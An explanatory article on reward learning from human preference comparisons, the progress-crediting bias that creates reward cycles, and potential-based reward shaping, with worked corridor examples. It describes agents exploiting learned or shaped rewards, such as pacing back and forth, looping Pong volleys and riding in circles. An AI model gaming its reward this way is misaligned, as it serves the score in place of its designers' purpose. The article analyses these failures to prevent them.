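# Learned progress rewards and the reward cycles they create

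## How a per-step reward is learned from judgements of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the reward. In a game, the score can usually serve as the reward. Most practical tasks have no score, and a rule written by hand tends to capture its author's purpose only roughly, so an agent can earn a high reward while serving that purpose badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function.

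A reward can be learned from people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A statistical model converts many such choices into a number for every step, and the agent trains on those numbers. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have used it to turn large language models into chat systems, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

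People who judge short clips of an agent tend to give credit for movement toward the goal, whether or not the agent gets there. A reward function fitted to their choices then rewards progress at each step. Sometimes this greatly speeds up learning, but it can also give the agent an incentive to make progress, undo it and make it again. Which of these happens depends on the exact form of the credit and on the task.

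### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, a description complete enough that nothing earlier matters for what happens next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a next state, either deterministically or at random, and the agent receives a reward. A transition is one such step from a state through an action to the next state. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

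As a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. The state is the square the agent is on. The agent starts on square 0 and can move one square left or right at each step, except on square 0, where a wall blocks the move left. Reaching square 3, the goal, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. All other moves give no reward.

A run from start to finish is an episode, and square 3 is a terminal state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a terminal state as an absorbing state, one that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 each time. This convention lets a finished episode continue forever without adding reward, so the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that don't.

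What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy gives two purposes for the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 10 on its third move, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that steps back once, from 1 to 0, needs five moves and gets about 6.6. With γ = 1 both would get 10, so stepping back would not reduce the return. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction stops at each step, so γ = 0.9 suits an agent that expects to last about ten steps.

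The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. In the corridor the optimal policy always moves right, and with γ = 0.9 the values of squares 0, 1 and 2 are 8.1, 9 and 10. Square 3 has value 0 because no further reward follows it. The first two moves give no reward, yet each takes the agent to a more valuable square. Someone watching the agent can see that improvement and may well prefer a clip because of it.

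### From comparisons to a reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides the problem into learning what to achieve, from a user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. For the first part, the agent acts in its environment, more or less at random at first, and the training system cuts its behaviour into segments. A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, with no reward attached. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each segment lasted one or two seconds. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task compared segments, taking three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than absolute scores.

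The two segments in a pair generally start from different states, because the method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment at will. In the corridor, a judge might have to compare an agent that starts on square 0 with one that starts on square 2. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the judge's answers harder to interpret, though their method worked anyway.

Each answer is recorded as two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, and a pair of weights μ. The weights are 1 and 0 if the judge prefers σ₁, and ½ and ½ if the judge finds the segments equally good. Pairs that the judge cannot compare are excluded from the data.

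Next comes an assumption about how the judge decides. Suppose that a function r̂, the learned reward, gives every step a number. Add up the numbers inside a segment to get its partial return, R̂(σ). The model then makes the probability of preferring σ₁ a logistic function of the difference:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(σ₁) − R̂(σ₂)]))

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. They adjust the model by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is very large.

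The assumption that only the summed reward inside the segment matters is a strong one. It leaves out where the segment starts and where it ends, and a rival account replaces the partial return with regret, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. Most work has nevertheless used partial return, partly because it makes the fitting easy. One picks the r̂ under which the recorded answers are most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

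loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred)]

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons.

In the corridor, let σ₁ be the walk from 0 through 1 to 2, and σ₂ the walk from 2 through 1 back to 0. A judge prefers σ₁. One candidate for r̂ is the corridor's true reward, which is 0 on all four of these moves. It gives a probability of one half that σ₁ is preferred, so this comparison adds about 0.69 to the loss. Another candidate gives 1 for every move right and 0 for every move left. The walks then sum to 2 and 0, the predicted probability is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The fit therefore favours the second candidate, even though the judge made no mistake and the first candidate is the reward that defines the task.

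In practice r̂ is a neural network. For language models it is often a pretrained model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). N segments make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, too many for a judge to compare them all. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained several networks and asked judges to compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, but this hurt performance on some tasks.

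In the second half of the procedure, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm treats r̂ as the environment's reward and adjusts the policy to maximise its discounted sum. The improved policy produces new segments, people compare them, and the fitting repeats with more data. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Their results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

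The procedure has changed little since then. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm and uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, as the judge. The training still alternates between updating the reward from preferences and updating the policy on the reward.

### What the fit leaves open

Fitting r̂ only requires its sums over short, separate segments to differ by the right amounts. Training the policy, however, adds up r̂ over an entire episode, in whatever order of steps the environment allows. A well-trained policy exploits what it can do after a segment ends, including returning to the start of the segment and repeating it, but no term in the fitting loss depends on these possibilities.

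Part of the trouble is that r̂ usually has no memory. It gives the move from square 1 to square 2 the same score whatever happened before. A judge who had watched the agent make that move and take it back four times would probably stop being impressed, but the judge sees only a clip, and r̂ gives the same reward the fifth time as the first. This is a design choice. Christiano and colleagues note that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, but theirs used the current observation and action for robots and the preceding four observations for Atari.

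Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot show whether the same constant has been added to the reward of every step. The constant raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this matters whenever an agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts. In their example, an agent moves through a grid and the reward is −1 per step until it reaches the goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal, even though the judges' answers are equally probable under both rewards.

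The corridor behaves the same way. Raise the reward of every move by 2, so that the last one pays 12, and leave the absorbing state at 0. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal now returns about 13.5. Pacing back and forth forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. As long as no segment runs on past the end of an episode, no quantity of comparisons could tell this reward from the original. (If some segments do run on, and the steps after the end have a fixed reward of 0, the constant no longer cancels.)

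Christiano and colleagues knew that the comparisons do not fix the zero point of r̂, so they rescaled its output to average zero. This convention gives no information about whether finishing is better than continuing. They also removed variable-length episodes, explaining that such endings leak information about the task. A robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the Atari agents received no signal that a game was over. Knox and colleagues suspect that the wider practice of fixing episode lengths arose partly from the problem of the unknown constant in the reward. When all episodes are equally long, the problem disappears because the constant adds the same total to every course of action. An agent can still spend a fixed-length episode repeating whichever steps score best.

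The formula for preferences adds up the rewards in a segment without discounting, while the policy maximises a discounted sum. The formula therefore assumes that the judge does not care when in the segment something happens. Adding a discount to the formula would not help when each segment is a single step, as in the best-known applications to language models. Knox and colleagues observe that the discount factor then has no effect on the fit, although changing it often changes which policy is best.

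Agents do exploit gaps in a learned reward. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training and did not update the reward after that. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, so human habits did not cause this behaviour. The researchers thought the early clips covered too little of what the agent later did, so the learned reward captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

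Continued feedback is a sensible remedy for gaps in the data, but it is less clear that it helps when the judge sees the new clips and likes them. In the racing game Enduro, for example, an agent that starts at random seldom overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. Training on the true score with the researchers' standard algorithm went poorly, and comparisons generated from the score had the same weakness. Human judges, however, tended, in the paper's words, to "reward any progress towards passing cars", and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. Leike and colleagues also count it as an advantage of learned rewards that a user with some insight into which actions lead to success can build hints into the feedback.

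Crediting progress can therefore help. But the resulting function rewards progress each time it occurs, so in the corridor an agent can repeatedly collect the reward for moving from square 1 to square 2 by going back to square 1 each time.

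## What people credit when they judge a segment

The corridor's true rewards cannot explain why the judge preferred the walk from square 0 to square 2 over the walk back. The judge may have noticed that the agent ended closer to the goal than it started, or may have approved of the decision to go right. In many tasks, judging by either criterion gives the same ranking of segments, but the rankings differ when luck affects the outcome. The two criteria can also lead to different values in the learned reward.

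### Reward, change in value and regret

Suppose a segment passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and earns the rewards r₀, …, rₙ₋₁. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under an optimal policy.

Partial return, the standard account, counts only r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ and ignores whatever the agent could still go on to earn.

Change in value is V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀). People who judge a segment by it credit the agent for improving its situation, whether or not any reward has arrived yet. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, walking from 0 to 2 raises the value from 8.1 to 10, a change of +1.9, and walking back changes it by −1.9.

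Regret measures the quality of the decisions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up these shortfalls with the sign reversed:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Knox and colleagues, who proposed this account in 2022, keep the logistic formula for preferences and replace the lead in partial return with a lead in regret:

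P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)]))

When transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, the three quantities fit together. An action then leads to one known next state, so Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is just rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁). Put this into the sum, and every value between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − [r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ)]

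or, with the sign reversed,

−regret = partial return + change in value

V\*(s₀) is the most the agent could have earned from its starting point. The term in square brackets is what it earned during the segment plus the most it can still earn. Regret is therefore the amount the agent lost during the segment, and it is never negative.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two segments from a task that gives the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Each segment lasts two steps and has a partial return of −2, so a judge who went by partial return would have no reason to prefer either. The value of a state here is minus the number of steps still needed to reach the goal. In one segment both steps lead away from the goal, so the value falls by 2 and the regret is 2 + 2 = 4,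 which counts the two steps taken and the two needed to get back. In the other segment both steps lead towards the goal, so the value rises by 2, which offsets the partial return of −2, and the regret is 0. The researchers prefer the segment with no regret and suspect that their readers will too.

With a discount factor, the value of the last state counts for less, because the agent reaches it later:

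regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV\*(sₙ)]

The corridor walk from 0 to 2 has a regret of 8.1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0, and the walk back has a regret of 10 − 0.81 × 8.1, or about 3.4. So regret explains the judge's choice, as change in value does.

Regret and partial return rank two segments the same way in the special case where transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, so only the rewards differ. The two measures disagree because people usually judge fragments of episodes.

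### When luck decides the outcome

Random transitions can make a good decision end badly or a poor one end well. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues use a small gamble to make a related point. An agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, or a risky one, which gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. Either action ends the episode, so three segments are possible. The risky action is better, with an average reward of 0.5, so V\* at the start is 0.5. The middle column of the table adds partial return to change in value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this sum the change in expected return.

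| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, wins | 11 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |

A judge of outcomes ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, while a judge of decisions rates the win and the loss equally and puts the safe action below both. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the safe action becomes the better choice. The judge of decisions then puts it above the other two, but the judge of outcomes keeps the same ranking. If the judge of outcomes never makes a mistake, the answers therefore contain no information about which action is better. Real judges do make mistakes, and if they make fewer when the gap between outcomes is large, how often they make them gives some indication of the size of the gap.

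The accounts still give the same value on average, because change in expected return is the optimal advantage plus the luck of the particular run, and that luck averages to zero. The mean of +10.5 and −10.5 is 0, the risky action's optimal advantage.

### How people judged a delivery game

In 2022 Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret explain human judgements. In their game, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. They chose a layout in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells.

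The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned the rules by playing, with every reward stated in dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of 143 people, the researchers dropped 58 because of their answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences.

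The researchers then computed how well each account predicted the answers, using the game's true reward and true optimal values. They measured this with the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, averaged over answers not used to set each account's scale. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, partial return 0.620 and regret 0.573. Regret predicts the answers clearly better than partial return, but its loss still corresponds to a typical probability of only about 56% for the answer a person gave. Answers of "same" lower this figure. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve the fit of either account.

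Change in value also mattered on its own. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to choose the segment with the greater rise in value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

A more flexible model fitted the relative weights people put on the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Pure partial return would give weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret would give −1, 1 and 1. The fitted proportions were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.548. People gave the end of the segment almost as much weight as the rewards in it, but gave the starting point only about half the weight it has under regret, so they seem to have judged the van's final position more than its progress.

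The study has limits that bear directly on reward cycles. Its transitions were deterministic, which made regret and change in expected return the same quantity, so the data cannot show whether people were approving of decisions or of progress. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so the losses do not measure how often the accounts would differ on ordinary clips. They later added more pairs solely to help the partial-return model learn. All the preferences concern one map and come from people who knew the exact reward for everything on it.

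### Attempts to change how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery game again to test whether people can be induced to follow a chosen account. In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The judgements of the first two groups moved significantly towards the quantity they saw. This method can't be used in practice, because computing either quantity requires the reward that the judgements are supposed to reveal. But the result does show that the same tastes can produce different answers when segments are presented differently.

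The researchers also trained people to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people in each condition. Both kinds of training worked in the delivery game. In a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because regret already fitted untrained people better than partial return fitted the people trained in it. This supports the 2022 result in a second game, though the groups were small.

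Changing the question had smaller effects. Nine people per condition saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the wording about immediate outcomes significantly shifted responses towards its intended account, partial return.

A further experiment addressed the question that the 2022 study left open by adding tunnels that carry the van to another tunnel at random. A sensible decision could then have an unlucky result, and regret no longer equalled change in expected return. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. With ten people per condition, it would be rash to conclude that people judge decisions rather than outcomes. There is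 good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a segment, but it is still uncertain what they look at when luck affects the outcome.

### The judge's beliefs and the agent's record

V\* is the true value of a state under the best possible policy, but a judge has only an opinion about it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a judge who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. This judge will prefer a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge. If a learning system knows the true map and treats this preference as a correct verdict on the robot's decisions, it can explain the preference only by inferring that the judge likes the left edge, and so it learns the wrong goal.

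Another proposed score, the bootstrapped return, adds V(sₙ) to the partial return. V is the judge's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learning system fits the reward and V as two separate functions and trains the agent on the reward alone. In chess, a judge may like clips in which the opponent's queen is captured. The system should attribute that preference to V, because the judge wants the capture only as a means to winning.

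In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, this method recovered the same reward from two artificial judges that had the same goal but conflicting beliefs about the walls. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy, about eight times as many as the whole delivery study collected. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels. The bootstrapped return leaves out the starting point, but people in the delivery game gave it about half weight, so their behaviour lay somewhere between this account and regret.

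A judge may also consider the agent's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, its behaviour was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted path). In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

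People praised the first step of that third episode when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise, even though the step was the same in all three conditions. On average, they gave the step +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if the dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if the dog had been good. The difference between the last two figures was not significant.

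MacGlashan and colleagues describe this feedback as an advantage, which is the return expected after the action minus the return expected if the learner follows its current policy. Regret compares each action with the best one, so even a perfect action gets no more than zero. With an advantage, a mediocre action can earn praise if the learner usually does worse, and the praise fades as the learner improves. This is a sensible way to teach, but a reward function that takes only the current step as input cannot represent it. The same step deserved praise in one condition and punishment in the other two, so a fit to the pooled answers could only average them. The experiment concerned feedback on single steps as they happened, but judges who compare short clips without knowing the agent's history have less opportunity to grade on improvement.

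### The case for partial return

Even if regret fits human answers better, partial return still has advantages, mainly that it is easier to compute. It requires only the rewards in the segment, while regret requires the optimal values under the reward being learned, which change whenever that reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using 70 policies whose behaviour they had worked out in advance. Their reward had only six adjustable weights, but the method was still slower and its loss fluctuated during training. They argue that researchers in neighbouring fields have overcome similar difficulties.

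Using the less accurate account can also make little practical difference. With a few hundred or more human preferences from the delivery game, both accounts led to near-optimal driving every time. Regret had its clearest advantage with fewer than about 90 preferences.

Assuming that judges go by regret is also risky if they don't. Marklund and Van Roy construct a case with a good state, where staying carries a tiny penalty, and a bad state, where every step carries a penalty of 1. Leaving the good state has no immediate penalty, so a judge who compares single steps by partial return will slightly favour leaving. A system that assumes this preference reflects regret concludes that the agent should leave, and the agent ends up in the bad state. Partial return is also easier to judge by, because the judge doesn't need an opinion about the best way to continue.

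The choice between partial return and regret has mattered less for language models so far. The usual training treats a whole reply as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standard method can be derived from either. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* offers the hypothesis that people who compare replies judge them by regret. The experiments described here do not test this hypothesis because they all used grid games.

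### How credit for progress enters the fitted score

The fitting procedure assumes that the judge adds up rewards, but it works just as well on any other quantity summed over steps. Knox and colleagues (2023) write the judge's total for a segment as a sum of some function g over its steps, and fitting the judge's answers recovers an approximation of g. This function is the reward if the judge goes by partial return, and the optimal advantage if the judge goes by regret. The second case raises the question of what happens when an agent treats the optimal advantage as its reward.

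Now take a judge who credits only progress. Let Φ(s) be the judge's estimate of how good state s is, which need not equal V\*(s). The judge prefers σ₁ with a probability that depends on how much more Φ rises over σ₁ than over σ₂. For any segment, the rise in Φ splits into steps:

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The right-hand side is a sum with one number per step, which is exactly the form that the learned reward r̂ must have. So the function

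r̂(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state, reproduces all the judge's preference probabilities. With enough data, no other function can achieve a lower loss. If the judge adds the rewards inside the segment to the progress, the same steps give

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When Φ equals V\* and transitions are deterministic, this is again the optimal advantage. None of the steps depends on an error by the judge or a failed fit. Marklund and Van Roy see signs of this in the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose learned rewards reflected anticipated reward as well as reward received.

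The formula contains no discount factor, because the preference model has none.

Equal-length comparisons don't determine the constant added to each step's reward, so r̂ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + c fits equally well for any c. The corridor's winning candidate, which gives 1 for each move right and 0 for each move left, has this form. Φ is half the number of the square, so a move right is worth +½ and a move left −½, and c is ½. A move right followed by a move left therefore adds up to 1, instead of the 0 it would add up to without the constant. So a judge who deducts for every step back exactly what they credited for the step forward can still leave the agent with a reward for going back and forth.

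The people in the delivery game did not deduct that much. Suppose that the weights from that study also held for single steps, which is an extrapolation from segments of three moves. The fitted score would then be proportional to

r + 0.53 [V\*(s′) − V\*(s)] + 0.41 V\*(s′)

The middle term is credit for progress and cancels when the agent returns to where it was, but the last term remains. Wherever V\* is positive, the last term rewards the agent each time it arrives in a good state, including one it has just left.

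## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

A judge who credits progress adds the term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the fitted reward, where Φ is the judge's opinion of how good each state is. Programmers add similar terms by hand to guide an agent that would otherwise wander for a long time before its first reward. These additions, called shaping terms, can backfire. In 1998, an agent that earned a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping terms leave the best behaviour unchanged. For an agent with discount factor γ, the safe form is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It differs from the judge's term only by the factor γ, but the guarantee depends on that factor and on the value of Φ at the end of an episode.

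### The theorem

Let R be the task's own reward and F(s, a, s′) any shaping term, so that the agent trains on R + F. The term F is potential-based if some function Φ gives each state one number such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. Φ is then the potential. The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, R + F has the same optimal policies as R, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever R is.
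- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The first half of the theorem establishes policy invariance. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, so it doesn't apply to the corridor, where an agent can pace forever. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first half to work by Porteus in 1975, before the 1999 paper, and credit Ng and colleagues with the partial converse.

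### Why every policy loses the same amount

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket and as −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, so the sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

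If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes its return by the same amount whatever it does, and does not change which policy is best.

Random transitions make no difference, because the identity holds for each run and therefore for the average. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping shifts the value of every policy, not just the optimal one, by −Φ(s). A policy that was half a point below the optimum stays half a point below it, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

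The name "potential-based" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the shaping term to a conservative force field, in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

In the corridor, let the potential Φ be the square's number, except at the goal, where it is 0, and let γ be 0.9. A move from square 1 to square 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The move back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. With discounting, one round trip totals 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, and pacing between the two squares forever totals −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1. Walking from square 1 to the goal earns 0.8 and then 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, for a discounted total of 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. Both totals equal −Φ(1). The returns from the two behaviours therefore differ only by the task's own reward of 10, which is discounted to 9 from square 1 and which the pacing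 agent never gets.

A common short explanation, that a cycle earns no shaping reward, is exactly right only when γ = 1. With discounting, a cycle of n steps from state s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). This was −0.19 in the example above, but it can also be positive. A natural choice for Φ is minus the number of moves still needed, which gives −2 on square 1, −1 on square 2 and 0 at the goal. Moving right from square 1 then earns 1.1, and moving back earns −0.8. This round trip is a reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns to its start with a positive sum of rewards. Pacing forever totals 2, but so does walking to the goal, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. A positive sum around a cycle therefore does not by itself show that a reward is dangerous, because the cycle must also earn more than the alternatives from the same state.

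### What other shaping terms can do

The necessity half of the result means that for any shaping term F that is not potential-based, one can construct an environment and a task reward for which adding F leads to a suboptimal policy. The same F can still be harmless in other tasks. Ng and colleagues write that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process that describes the task).

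The score that fitted the judge's choice in the corridor, 1 for each move right and 0 for each move left, illustrates both possibilities. If we add it to the task's reward as a bonus, walking from square 1 to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 of the bonus, and pacing forever collects 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, which is about 3.36 more. The bonus is not potential-based, because two routes from the same square have different totals. With a reward of 10 at the goal, worth 9 from square 1, walking to the goal is still the best policy. With a goal reward of only 1, worth 0.9, the best policy is to pace forever. The best policy changes at a goal reward of about 3.7.

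The same method works in general. Jenner and colleagues prove that a bounded shaping term must be potential-based if, from each state, it gives the same total along every infinite route. Any other bounded term therefore favours one route over another from some state. If a task reward favours the other route by a smaller amount, adding the shaping term reverses their ranking, provided that the agent can choose between the two.

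The 1999 proof allowed any transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues found that partial knowledge of the environment, such as where the walls are, mostly does not make more shaping terms safe. If the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches, and the task reward could be anything, only potential-based terms preserve the optimal policies. Knowing the whole task does help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve optimal policies in a given task, and these include more than potential-based shaping, as in the corridor with a reward of 10. But someone who learns a reward because they cannot write down the task reward can't check how large a bonus they can add without changing the optimal policies.

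### Endings, bounds and the discount factor

The table gives the discounted shaping total from square 1, excluding the task's own reward, for the correct form and three departures from it.

| Shaping in the corridor, γ = 0.9 | Walk to the goal | Pace forever |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(goal) = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Φ(goal) = 3 | 1.43 | −1 |
| No shaping reward on the last move | 0.8 | −1 |
| Φ(goal) = 0, factor γ missing from the term | −0.8 | 0.53 |

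In the second row, the goal keeps the number of its square, 3, as its potential. The last move then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 instead of −2, and walking to the goal gives a discounted total of 0.8 + 0.63 = 1.43. This is 2.43 more than pacing, and the difference equals 0.81 × 3, the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term left over from the telescoping sum. In an endless run this term shrinks to zero, but here the run stops after two moves, so the term remains and biases the agent toward ending the episode.

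This bias is harmless in the corridor because ending the episode is the task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes a case with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

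This example is consistent with the theorem, which applies the shaping term to every transition, including those from the absorbing state to itself. With Φ(goal) = 3, each of these transitions would add a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. From the third step on, their discounted sum is −2.43, which exactly cancels the bias. Training programs omit these rewards because they stop the run at the goal. Setting Φ to zero at the end of the run makes the omitted rewards zero.

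Giving no shaping reward on the last move does not fix the problem, as Grześ, who had suggested it in earlier work, shows in 2017. In the third row of the table, the agent keeps the 0.8 it earned for reaching square 2, and if there were several exits, the differences between the squares just before them would bias the choice. With Φ(goal) = 0, the last move takes back all the credit for progress so far. The agent therefore loses 2 points when it reaches the goal, but the 10 points it receives for arriving outweigh that loss.

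A potential learned from people's judgements is likely to break this condition. A judge who credits progress will usually rate the finished task highest, so the fitted Φ is largest where it has to be zero, and the designer must overwrite that value.

The condition also applies to runs that hit a time limit. Grześ counts any state in which a run stops as terminal for that run, though the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue. If a run starts on square 1 and time runs out after a single move to square 2, the agent would otherwise keep a shaping reward of 0.8. With a potential of zero at the cut-off, the shaping reward is −1, the same total as for every other run from square 1. A late cut-off matters less when γ is below 1, because the discounted potential of the last state shrinks as the run gets longer, but it doesn't shrink when γ = 1.

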